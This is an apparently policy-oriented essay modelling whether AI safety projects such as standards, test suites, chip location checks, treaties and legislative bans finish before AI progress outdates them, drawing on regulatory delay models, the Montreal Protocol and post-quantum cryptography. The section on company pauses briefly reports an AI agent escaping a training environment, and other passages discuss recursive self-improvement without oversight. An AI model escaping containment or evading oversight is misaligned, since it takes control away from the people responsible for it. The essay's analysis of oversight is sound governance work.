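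**Location checks on AI chips** would take 17 months if a one-year technical plan overran by 45%. If they wait for the Chip Security Act, they could take 31 months from the bill's introduction. The checks stay useful until a dangerous model can be trained on too few chips to track. In the previous section's example, the number of chips needed falls from 10,000 to one in 27 months at the fastest estimated rate of algorithmic progress, and in about 100 months at the slowest. Both figures overstate how long the checks would be useful, because they would lose most of their value before the number reached one.

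| Project | Median time to build | Median useful life | Chance the design still fits | Average useful service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard on human oversight | 36–46 months | 24–60 months | 18–76% | 3–37 months |
| Test suite | 8–12 months | 11–22 months | 44–92% | 4–17 months |
| Chip location checks | 17–31 months | 27–100 months | 42–99% | 9–101 months |

In the middle of these ranges, the chances of being ready in time are about 46% for the standard, 73% for the test suite and 87% for the location checks. The order is more believable than the exact percentages. The test suite will probably be ready in time but, like METR's enlarged suite, it won't last long afterwards.

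Other projects of the same type can have very different odds. EN 18286 deals with company procedures, so its median life might be ten years. If it takes a median of 41 months to build, it has a 93% chance of being ready in time. New chips with stronger security would take two to five years to make up most of the stock, or about three to seven with a 45% overrun. Using the same useful lives as for the location checks, their chance of being ready in time ranges from 5% to 93%. That range is too wide to base a decision on, but it shows that research on the rate of algorithmic progress would be more useful than a more careful construction schedule.

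### Other models of regulatory delay

Published models mostly estimate the harm from delay, not the chance that a finished design still fits. The closest comparison is Kim's *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI* (2026), which is based on the dates of the EU's AI Act. Kim draws one S-shaped curve for the spread of AI and another for the spread of the institutions that govern it, and defines the "social burden" of delay as the area between the curves where AI is ahead.

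In Kim's baseline, institutions start to take effect when the Act entered into force, 1.67 years after ChatGPT's release, and take two years to go from 10% to 90% coverage. Starting one year earlier reduces the burden by 64%, while cutting the rollout from two years to one reduces it by 30%. The earlier start brings every level of coverage forward by a year, but the faster rollout brings the midpoint forward by only half a year.

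That reasoning is sound for a gap of this kind, but the calibration is doubtful. The Commission proposed the Act before ChatGPT appeared, so the 1.67 years don't measure a late start. Kim also uses the growth of training compute to represent the spread of AI through society, though that spread is usually much slower. Most importantly, institutions in Kim's model keep full coverage once they reach it, so they never become outdated. Kim accepts that the percentages illustrate a general pattern and are not precise predictions.

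*Lagged Regulation of Energy Industries* (Heyes, 1995) shows that delay can be useful. In its model, a regulator must tighten a pollution standard when someone invents a cleaner technology, but can choose how long to wait. A longer wait gives the polluting company more time at the lower costs of the old standard, so it has more reason to invent the technology itself. It also gives outside inventors less reason to try, so the best delay depends on whose research matters more.

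Something similar could happen in AI safety if regulators made each new safety method compulsory as soon as a developer invented it. However, each unit of pollution always does the same harm in Heyes's model. If AI becomes more dangerous during the delay, waiting does more harm than it does in the model.

A rule could also be designed to change with the technology. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a company that learns about a technology both by scaling it up and by waiting. They show that the regulator can best protect against the worst case by limiting how fast the company scales up and adjusting the limit as new information arrives. Such a rule could have a very long useful life because it is designed to be revised. The regulator would still need up-to-date measurements of the technology, which come from test suites with short useful lives.

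### Where the model could be wrong

The lognormal curve makes extreme delays too rare. Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite a study of 106 software projects in which the slowest took about 6.7 times as long as planned. With the inputs used here, the curve predicts that only about one project in 15,000 would be that late. Flyvbjerg and colleagues' own schedule data, which fit a power law, also suggest more extreme delays. Correcting for this would hardly change the chance of finishing in time, because a project that takes several times as long as planned will usually be outdated under either curve.

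**Overruns and AI speed may not be independent.** Faster AI progress shortens a design's useful life and can also lengthen the project by forcing revisions. If the correlation between ln *R* and ln *L* were −0.5, the 24-month plan's chance would barely change, from 42% to 43%. The six-month version's chance of being outdated would nearly double, from 4% to 8%. If the AI progress that shortened useful lives also helped people build faster, the correlation would be positive, and the six-month version would be even less likely to be outdated.

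**It is hard to say when a standard's useful life starts.** The estimate for the human oversight standard counts from the Commission's request, which fixes the subject. But the drafters can change the text until they finish drafting, and EN 18286 took effect only about 11 months after its drafting ended. If the human oversight standard also took 11 months, and its useful life were counted from the end of drafting, its chance of being finished while its design still fits would be 86–99% instead of 18–76%. Counting from the end of drafting is right if the danger is an outdated test or definition in the text. But if the danger is that the request covers the wrong systems, the count should start at the request, because better drafting can't fix that.

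The end of a useful life is just as unclear. Cotra reported that METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That was too wide to compare the model closely with its rivals, but it did show that the model could do several hours of work. Formal definitions don't remove the ambiguity. Akhtar and colleagues call a test saturated when sampling error is too large to separate the best models and their scores are near the test's ceiling. They sorted tests into five levels of saturation, but when they changed how much the number of questions counted, only about a fifth of the tests stayed at the same level, though the order of the tests changed much less.

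Some lawyers would expect designs to last much longer. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that a well-designed legal system rarely needs to change for new technology, and that tailoring rules to technology can make the law less adaptable. This is a good reason to expect a general duty, such as a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, to last for decades. It is less relevant to projects that have to name a particular test or number of chips.

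**A project can help before it is finished.** In the model, a project has no value until it is complete, but companies can plan from a draft standard, and an evaluation body can test some AI models while it is still hiring. Coverage would often be a better measure than a completion date. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), on AI in robots and other machines, proposes measuring coverage alongside institutions' response time. Location checks that covered half the chips after a year could already help find smuggled ones, although they couldn't yet verify a treaty.

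The model also leaves out political cancellation, which ended the AI Diffusion rule before its design was outdated. If a government had a 10% chance each year of cancelling the 24-month project, the chance of finishing while its design still fits would fall from 42% to about 34%.

**An outdated project can do harm.** If people trust a test or rule that no longer works, they may take fewer precautions than they would without it. Suppose a project that still fits does one unit of good and an outdated one does *c* units of harm. Ignoring building costs, a project with a probability *p* of fitting does more good than harm on average if *c* is less than *p* / (1 − *p*). The 24-month plan with a 45% overrun meets that condition if an outdated project does less than 72% as much harm as a working one does good. For the six-month version, the limit is about 22 times as much harm as good.

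That harm could last a long time. Wansley (2015) observes that outdated health, safety and environmental rules persist because agencies have incentives not to act, face pressure from regulated firms, and give other matters priority.

The harm an outdated project does depends on whether anyone notices that it has failed. Evaluators notice when models beat a test for dangerous abilities, but a dangerous model can fall below an outdated training compute threshold without alerting anybody.

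## Would it help to wait, to build faster with AI, or to slow AI down?

A safety project is more likely to be finished in time if its builders work faster or if AI changes more slowly. AI tools could help the builders work faster, and because those tools improve every few months, a team that waits to start might finish sooner than if it had started right away.

### Waiting for better tools

In the 1999 paper *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, Gottbrath, Bailin and three other astronomers at the University of Arizona calculated when a researcher should put off a long computation. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, and that the researcher buys one computer and uses it for the whole job. If the job would take 41.2 months on a computer bought today, the researcher finishes soonest by waiting a year to buy the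 computer, a little over three months earlier than by starting at once.

The same reasoning applies to any tool that keeps improving. If tools double in speed every *d* months and a job takes *W* months with today's tools, a team that waits *s* months finishes after this many months:

*s* + *W* × 2^(−*s*/*d*)

Waiting longer increases the first term but shrinks the second. The total is smallest when

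*s* = *d* × log₂(*W* × ln 2 / *d*)

After that delay, the work takes *d* / ln 2 months, however big the job is. A team should start immediately if today's tools would finish the job in less than *d* / ln 2 months. For the astronomers' computers, the cut-off is 26 months.

Suppose a safety project needs 24 months of work and its tools double in speed every six months. Both numbers are invented. The project finishes soonest if it starts after about 8.8 months. The work then takes another 8.7 months, so the project finishes after about 17.5 months instead of the 24 it would take if it started immediately.

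The six-month figure may be roughly right for some kinds of work. In METR's trial on a fixed research task, people using Claude Fable 5 worked 1.8 times as fast as people using the older Opus 4.6, nearly a doubling. But this was a pilot with a single programming task, and most work on a safety project is harder to define.

The calculation also assumes that the team keeps the tools it starts with. That made sense for a computer in 1999, but a team that uses AI can switch to a better model when it appears. If the team starts immediately and keeps switching, it finishes after *d* × log₂(1 + *W* × ln 2 / *d*) months. In this example that is about 11.5 months, six months before the team that waited. Better tools are therefore rarely a reason to delay a whole project, though they can be a reason to delay a decision that is hard to reverse, such as the design of a secure chip.

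Waiting also depends on tools continuing to improve. *Simulations* (2012), which repeats the astronomers' argument, warns that Moore's law is only an extrapolation and will fail at some point. If the tools in the example stopped improving as soon as the team began its nine-month wait, the project would finish after 33 months, about 9 months later than if the team had started immediately. Since the expected improvement would save only 6.5 months, waiting saves time on average only if the chance of that improvement is above 58%.

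Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, applied a similar calculation to a voyage to Barnard's Star, six light years away. A crew that leaves early may be overtaken by a faster ship that leaves later, so each generation has a reason to leave the voyage to the next, which Kennedy calls the incentive trap. A crew can avoid the trap by calculating the departure date that gives the earliest arrival, because anyone who leaves after that date arrives later. If growth continues at about 1.4% a year, the best time to leave is about 635 years from now, and the journey then takes 145 years (quoted in Futility Closet, *The Incentive Trap*, 2020). Kennedy also thought it would be wrong to delay in the hope of a sudden breakthrough (quoted on Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar travel).

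A standards committee could fall into the same trap by waiting, since next year's models will probably be better at drafting than this year's. But the committee has less reason to wait than Kennedy's crew, whose destination, Barnard's Star, will still be there in 780 years. The accident that a standard is meant to prevent could happen during the delay.

### When half the job is negotiation

Faster tools don't help much with negotiation. Suppose 12 months of the 24-month project are negotiation, which takes that long whatever the tools, and the other 12 are technical work. The tools still double in speed every six months, and the team does all the technical work with the tools it has when that work starts.

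| Order of work | Total time |
|---|---|
| Technical work, then negotiation | 24 months |
| Wait 9 months, then technical work, then negotiation | 25 months |
| Negotiation, then technical work | 15 months |

Negotiating first is by far the fastest option. By the end of the negotiations, the tools have doubled in speed twice, so the technical work takes 12 / 4 = 3 months. The team gets better tools without being idle. Waiting nine months saved time when tools could speed up the whole job, but now it makes the project finish slightly later than not waiting.

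However fast the tools become, this project will take at least 12 months. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made the same point about parallel computing in 1967, when he observed that some of the overhead has to happen in sequence and that this alone would "place an upper limit on throughput" (quoted in *How Amdahl's low restricts supercomputer applications and building ever bigger supercomputers*, 2017).

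Negotiators need something to argue about, so a team has to do some of the technical work before the end. But it can put off the polished draft and detailed tests while people settle what the project is for, who takes part and who decides. Those questions don't get easier as models improve.

An early start has other advantages that the arithmetic leaves out, including the chance to learn by doing. AISI learned from running tests that a limit on computing can make a model look weaker than it is, which it could hardly have discovered by waiting.

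Evaluators also need time to earn a company's trust. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5 in June, it worked mainly through the same kind of connection that software developers use, plus "a small amount of additional information" from Anthropic. For Mythos 5.2, METR also had answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. By October, it was examining Anthropic's research from the inside, with much more internal information. The earlier evaluations may not have led to the later access, but a company seems unlikely to give that much access to an evaluator it had never worked with.

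Starting early also matters if a crisis creates a political opportunity, because a team that starts after the crisis may still be hiring when politicians lose interest. The White House Accord came only about two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and the companies later agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026. An audit firm founded in response to the Accord would have had little time to recruit people, let alone develop methods.

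Starting early doesn't require everyone's agreement. In *Who Can Say No?*, McKee (2026) examined fifty older mechanisms for controlling decisions and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. Mechanisms that spread are easier to find than ones that went nowhere, so the sample probably makes acting alone look more successful than it is. Still, the finding suggests that such mechanisms usually start with a small step.

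### What AI can speed up

METR's November 2026 update provides the most direct evidence on whether AI can write safety tests, but the reported findings seem to conflict. METR's staff found none of the models' evaluation designs useful, yet Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

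The most likely explanation is that a design can be passable without being worth using. METR's verdict therefore fell between "useless" and "borderline useful". Models could not yet replace METR's test designers, though they had improved noticeably in a year. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends will remain hard to establish on tasks like this, where success is hard to verify.

Other evaluations found a similar weakness in judgment. In June, METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on only 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model completed some that no public model METR had previously tested could do. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

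Mythos 5.2 improved substantially on tasks with checkable answers, but METR (2026) still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. Owen (2026) reaches the same conclusion in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, based on early results from Epoch AI's InnovationEval test.

A safety team needs far less than full automation. AI can save a researcher a lot of time while a person still chooses the questions. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, which suggests that this is happening on a large scale, though METR cautioned that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. A safety team with the same models might gain less, because Anthropic has far more computing power than any evaluation body.

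Evidence about drafting standards is much weaker. *NIST AI RMF 1.0* (Saxton, 2026) compares the 72 items in NIST's risk framework with a separate set of controls for organisations adopting AI. Saxton drafted the comparison with AI help on 9 November and reviewed it the next day, rating confidence as high for 62 items and medium for the other 10. These ratings are a self-assessment by one person. The example shows that AI can make cross-referencing quick, but a standards committee spends much of its time on disagreements that a lone author doesn't have.

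The table gives a rough judgement of which steps AI can shorten.

| Step | Can AI shorten it? | What limits the saving |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing standards and writing drafts | Yes | People have to check the text |
| Repairing test software and looking for cheating | Yes | People have to settle doubtful cases |
| Designing new tests | A little so far | Models' judgment |
| Timing people on long tasks | No | A 40-hour task takes a person 40 hours |
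| Reaching agreement, voting and ratifying | Hardly | People need time to consult and persuade each other |
| Making and installing secure chips | Partly | Factories, and how fast owners add or replace chips |

EN 18286, the first European AI standard, shows how much this distinction matters. It took 41 months, including about 30 for drafting. If AI had doubled the speed of all drafting, the standard would have taken about 26 months. But suppose only a third of the drafting time went on research and writing, and the rest on arguments between experts. If AI had made only the research and writing faster, even four times as fast, the standard would still have taken about 34 months.

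AI also speeds up the developers whose models the safety team is trying to keep up with. Under the redesign formula in the previous section, a 24-month project takes 54 months if the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months and each doubling requires two months of revision. If AI made both the developers and all of the team's work twice as fast, the project would take 27 months, but the horizon would still double 15 times in that period. If the developers became twice as fast but AI sped up only half of the team's work, the project would take 108 months. Each revision would take 1.5 of the 1.8 months between doublings, leaving little time for the rest of the project. AI would have to double the speed of more than 70% of the team's work to keep the project from taking longer than 54 months.

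The main weakness of relying on AI to help slow safety projects catch up is that the work AI speeds up most, such as programming with checkable results, makes up more of a developer's job than of a standards committee's or a treaty negotiator's.

### What a slowdown would buy

When the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, the people drafting the standards got more time, but AI kept advancing. Slowing AI would give them more time and also make the standards last longer.

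The model in the previous section gives a rough estimate of how much slowing AI would help. A project planned for 24 months, with a typical overrun and a design that lasts a median of 30 months, has a 42% chance of being finished while its design still fits. If AI progressed at half the speed and the design therefore lasted twice as long, the chance would be 77%. If all AI progress stopped for one year, starting when the team settled the design, the chance would be about 64%. If that pause started two years later, the chance would be about 55%, because some designs would already be outdated and some projects already finished. An early pause would therefore help more, but governments and companies may take years to agree on one.

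A slowdown would delay the benefits of AI, including tools for safety teams and for defence against cyberattacks. Developers could also keep collecting chips and ideas during a pause, then advance unusually fast when it ended. The calculation above does not account for that possibility.

### Limits that move

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that AI companies agree to limit how far superintelligence (AI much more capable than people) exceeds human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

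Their central reason is that people may be unable to control AI even if developers managed to give it exactly the right goals. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes them as writing that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". They want shared rules so that a cautious company doesn't fall behind its rivals.

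Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not propose where to put the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They left society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders similarly wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that they wanted people around the world to decide democratically on the bounds for AI, but admitted that they didn't yet know how to design a mechanism for this.

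The proposal also contains a tension. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman call it imperative to keep building smarter AI and acknowledge that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. Governments that believe this will be reluctant to accept a limit, especially one their rivals might ignore.

OpenAI favours perplexity as a shared measure of capability. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested it the week before. A language model gives a probability to each word or part of a word that might come next in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to what actually came next. Its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and is lower for better models. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing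 among eight equally likely words.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that developers need to avoid letting AI build better AI (recursive self-improvement) without human oversight. He also considers loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text.

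But Kaplan argues that, as the basis for a limit, loss misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The proposed measure leaves out reinforcement learning because it comes after pretraining. A company could stop pretraining just before the limit and use the rest of its computing power for reinforcement learning, which would make its model more capable without changing the measured loss.

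The objection is strong, because the computation a model uses while answering already creates much the same problem for training compute thresholds. It is weaker against Pachocki's full proposal, which would combine loss with other measurements. The proposal would also tie each limit to a milestone in a company's ability to understand and monitor its models, so the limit would not depend on capability alone.

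Companies already measure loss, so the measure this system needs is nearly ready. To compare their results fairly, they would need to test their models on the same text and keep that text out of the training data. Arranging this might take months rather than years. Agreeing on what counts as adequate monitoring is harder. OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which requires the kind of test that evaluators already struggle to write.

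Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measures that could help, covering how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. Anthropic also plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations verify its safety practices and report incidents, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

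This could provide the checks that the OpenAI proposal lacks, but only if the evaluators can publish what they find. Under METR's existing arrangements, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of its Mythos 5.2 evaluation before METR approved the final text, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in the October assessment.

### A ban in law

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency", as Newsweek reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026).

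A law has an advantage over a voluntary limit because a company can't opt out of it when a rival pulls ahead. A law also doesn't need a perfect measure of every new capability if it stops development well before the dangerous level.

One objection is that such a margin would cover too much. The libertarian magazine Reason argued in November that the act would criminalise AI that already exists. Drawing the line later would reduce this problem but leave less room for error. A list of precursor traits could also become outdated if ordinary models acquire those traits or a dangerous model lacks them.

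An American ban also wouldn't bind developers in other countries. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are only months behind the leading closed models. If American developers paused, foreign developers would soon overtake them, unless having no new American models to learn from slowed the foreign developers a great deal.

The ban, like other safety projects, would have to be finished in time. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters would have to reintroduce it. If it then took 19 months, as long as the Chip Security Act has already spent in Congress, it would become law in August 2028. Judging by other regulators, a new department might need another one to two years to start work. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so on their timeline the ban would come too late.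 If AI advances more slowly, or a serious accident makes Congress act faster, the ban could still arrive in time.

Casar has said that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement is a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would affect fewer ordinary products, but officials would need to know what companies are doing internally to enforce it. They would also have to decide how much companies may use AI for research, since AI already does a good deal of it.

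### Companies that stop by themselves

A company can halt its own work much faster than a legislature can halt it. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a training environment, "at a real competitive cost", according to Altman and Brockman. That is better evidence than a promise to pause. The pause did not stop all progress, since OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same month.

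McKee notes that the heads of the largest AI companies said publicly in September that progress is too fast and that none of them can slow down alone. OpenAI's pause suggests that a company can stop briefly, but it would lose more customers and staff in a longer halt. A promise to halt until safeguards exist is therefore most likely to fail when the safeguards take longest to build. The company that made the promise also usually decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

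McKee proposes ways to make such commitments easier to check. A company would name the person responsible for each important decision. It would also give a supervisor the authority to stop the work, and show that this authority is real by using or testing it. Finally, it would publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check one. If a company finished a new model every three months, but its only checking team needed four months for each model and worked on one at a time, the delay would grow by a month with every model. A single company could publish those figures now, without waiting for a law or for its rivals to agree.

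## How can safety projects be designed to stay useful?

People who build safety projects can choose the design, even though they can't count on better tools or a slowdown in AI. Engineers and governments have tried at least six ways of building things that have to last while the world changes, with mixed results.

### Start with a small version that works

A nuclear reactor generates no electricity until it is complete. The French utility EDF started building one at Flamanville in December 2007, planned to open it in 2012, and connected it to the grid in December 2024. The builders of London Array, an offshore wind farm in the Thames Estuary, began work at sea in March 2011. The first turbines were supplying electricity by October 2012, about six months before all 175 were running.

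Flyvbjerg thinks this kind of difference explains much of the record on overruns. Builders who repeat a small unit many times get better at it, can correct a mistake before repeating it, and have something useful if they stop early. In his book with Gardner, the mean cost overrun is 1% for solar power, 13% for wind power and 120% for nuclear power.

The comparison is suggestive, but reactors differ from solar panels in other ways besides the number of identical parts, such as having to contain radioactive material. Making reactors smaller hasn't yet solved the problem. In November 2023, the American company NuScale and a group of utilities in Utah cancelled a plant made of small factory-built reactors after the expected price of its electricity rose by about half. In the largest study of IT projects, short projects had cost overruns much like those of long ones. So a safety project split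 into small parts may be just as late overall. The more dependable benefit is that people can use the first part sooner.

Suppose a 24-month test suite is split into four modules, built one after another and released as each is finished. Each is planned to take six months but takes 45% longer. The first is ready after 8.7 months and the last after 34.8. By then the first three have been available for a combined 52 months, while a suite released all at once would only just have become available. If a government cancelled the project after 20 months, two modules would already be finished. The team can also design each module just before building it, so the fourth would reflect AI as it was after 26 months.

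Building a project in parts works only if each part is useful alone. Europe's AI standards come in parts, but following EN 18286 gives a company a presumption of compliance only for quality management. The company still has to show in some other way that it meets the other requirements. A treaty between rivals is even harder to divide, since a state may refuse to limit its own AI training until it can check everyone else's. Builders can also be tempted to start with the easy parts and never reach the hard ones. Britain's AISI started quickly without legal powers, and three years later it still has none.

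### Fix the duty and leave the numbers adjustable

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, can be changed in two ways. Governments have to amend the treaty to control a new chemical, and an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. They can tighten the limits on a chemical already listed by adopting an "adjustment", which binds every party without ratification.

The *Montreal Protocol* sets out how its parties can adjust it. They start from regular scientific assessments. The secretariat circulates any proposal at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it. The parties then try to reach consensus, with a two-thirds vote as a last resort. According to a clause quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, the decision takes effect six months after the treaty's depositary notifies the parties, unless they choose another date.

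One set of adjustments took only about 14 months, counting the notice before the meeting. The parties adopted it in Vienna on 7 December 1995, and it took effect on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). The changes can be tiny. *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* replaces "three point one" with "two point eight" in the formula that caps one family of chemicals. By comparison, the Kigali Amendment of October 2016, which added a new family, took more than two years to enter into force, and then only for countries that had ratified it.

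The parties used the procedure at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018, according to the UN Environment Programme's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol*. The original treaty required industrial countries only to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, CFCs, by the end of the century. Adjustments in 1990 changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and further ones in 1992 brought the date forward to 1996. The ozone layer is now recovering. The procedure isn't the only reason, because chemical companies had found substitutes, but without it the parties would have had to wait for ratifications each time the scientific findings got worse.

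The AI Act has a similar arrangement for its training compute threshold. Article 51 lets the European Commission change the number through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The Commission can also apply the same rules to a model below the threshold if it is capable enough. But the threshold is still 10^25 floating-point operations, even though training has become far more efficient since lawmakers chose it. The Act requires the Commission to change the number "when necessary", but Article 51 sets no timetable for deciding whether a change is needed. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, meet every year and must assess the controls at least every four years, so someone regularly has to justify leaving a number unchanged.

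Adjustable numbers don't help when the danger comes from something the treaty or law doesn't cover. *Considerations on Expedited Procedures for Listing New Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2003), a report for the European Commission, examined faster ways to add chemicals to the Montreal Protocol, because the adjustment procedure couldn't add them. The AI Act's research exemption creates the same kind of problem. The Commission could cut the compute threshold to a thousandth of its present value without changing how the Act treats a model still in testing.

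Rules that officials can tighten easily may also be easy to weaken. Under the Montreal Protocol, industrial countries were due to stop using the pesticide methyl bromide in 2005, except for "critical uses". American growers pressed for exemptions, and the United States got permission to use more than a third of its 1991 amount in 2005. The exemptions shrank over the following decade, so the lobbying delayed the phase-out but didn't stop it.

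One safeguard is to require majorities from separate groups. Under the Montreal Protocol's London Amendment of 1990, published by UNEP, a vote on an adjustment needs a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others, as well as two-thirds overall. Another safeguard is to make rules harder to loosen than to tighten. A safety standard could let its technical committee make a test harder on its own but require a public consultation before making it easier. The drawback is that a test that was too strict from the start would take longer to correct.

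### Plan the replacement before it is needed

Cryptographers expect their work to become outdated. Every encryption method depends on a mathematical problem that nobody can solve quickly, and somebody may eventually find a way to do so. In December 2016, NIST invited researchers to submit "post-quantum" methods, meant to resist future quantum computers. It published the first three standards almost eight years later, in August 2024. NIST's *Workshops and Timeline* (2017), a page the agency still updates, lists five public conferences before publication and a sixth in September 2025.

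NIST's eight years were mostly well spent, though that would be far too slow by the measures used for AI. The quantum computers that the standards are meant to protect against did not yet exist, and outsiders used the time to attack the candidate algorithms. In 2022 researchers broke two of the leading candidates, Rainbow and SIKE, with ordinary computers. NIST also avoided relying on one kind of mathematics. Two of its first three standards use lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and the third does not. In 2025 it chose another non-lattice method as a backup.

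That caution was tested in November 2026, when an AI model at Anthropic found a new quantum attack on some lattice problems. Anthropic told several cryptographers on 16 November and published on the 30th. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of experts, even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the weakest settings of NIST's lattice standards this way. Older attacks would need far fewer operations, and even those attacks are far out of reach. The panel expects the new attack to improve, however. It advised people to keep moving to the new standards, combine methods that use different mathematics, and build systems that let them replace any one method quickly.

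NIST (2026) responded on 3 December. It remained confident in its standards, told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the switch, and said that it and other cryptographers urgently needed to re-evaluate their projections. It could respond within days partly because much of the work was already done. In October, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) had set out which old standards were vulnerable and what should replace them.

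Getting people to use the replacement is much slower. Barker, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility*, describe two earlier cases:

- NIST standardised AES, a strong encryption method, in 2001. It did not ban the stopgap that AES replaced, Triple DES, until 2024.
- Researchers found a weakness in SHA-1, a method for producing digital fingerprints of data, in 2005. NIST told federal agencies in 2006 to stop using it for digital signatures by the end of 2010. It now wants SHA-1 gone completely by the end of 2030.

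The cause in both cases was that so many systems had the old method built in. "Crypto agility" means designing systems so that engineers can change the method without rebuilding everything else. Barker and colleagues point out that a device with a fixed key size must be thrown away when that size becomes unsafe, so planning for the change from the start is usually cheaper. Even cryptographers have been slow to do this. The American standards organisation asked for views on coordinating standards for agility only in November 2026, as ANSI's *Preparing for Quantum* (2026) explains.

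The delay has become more dangerous. On 2 December, US agencies disclosed that AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to switch faster (Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*).

Agility carries a risk, because while two systems support both an old method and a new one, an attacker may be able to trick them into using the old one. Researchers showed in 2015 that many websites were vulnerable to this attack because they still accepted deliberately weak encryption from the 1990s. Safety tests could have the same problem. If a standard accepts results from either of two editions of a test, a developer whose model does badly on the new edition can submit results from the old one instead.

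Planning to replace a test suite mostly means starting on the next one early enough. If a new suite takes ten months to build and the time horizon of the best models doubles every 3.6 months, the horizon grows about sevenfold while the team works. The team should therefore start the next suite when the best model's horizon reaches one-seventh of the longest task the current suite measures reliably. METR's enlarged suite was reliable up to 16 hours, and a seventh of that is about 2.3 hours. OpenAI's o3 was already close to that in April 2025, nine months before METR released the suite. At the recent rate, METR would have needed to begin each suite well before finishing the previous one, which would have required two teams instead of one.

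### Set a date for review, and decide what expires

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the choice between acting too early and waiting for proof an "evidence dilemma", much like Collingridge's. The usual answer is scheduled review, in which lawmakers act on what they know and set a date to reconsider.

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, takes this approach. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it at least once a year. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must also recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, including its definition of the most capable models. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), presents the law as a way to produce evidence for better rules later. New York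 and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

The first recommendations aren't due until next month, so nobody knows how well this will work. The department can only recommend changes, and the legislature would have to pass a bill to make them. That keeps officials from quietly weakening the law, but it also means an outdated definition could stay in force through several reviews.

A year may also be too long. The International AI Safety Report needed two shorter updates between its first edition in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) recommends reviews every three or six months for public bodies that use AI, along with triggers that automatically tighten controls when a certain capability or type of incident appears. The triggers seem better than the scheduled reviews because they respond to how fast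 AI actually changes. Xavier hasn't tested the framework.

Sunset clauses go further, because the law ends on a set date unless legislators renew it. Their record is poor. Sometimes renewal becomes routine. Congress set sixteen surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act to expire in December 2005, then made fourteen of them permanent in 2006. The deadlines on the other two did help bring about one reform, when Congress ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2015. At other times a useful law lapses because legislators are busy or quarrelling. The law that protected American companies from lawsuits for sharing information about cyberattacks expired on 30 September 2025, during a dispute over the federal budget, and Congress took about six weeks to revive it.

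Reviews also take work. About three dozen American states passed general sunset laws between 1976 and 1981, which made legislators periodically justify keeping many agencies. Roughly a third of those states later repealed or suspended their laws, partly because the reviews took so much time.

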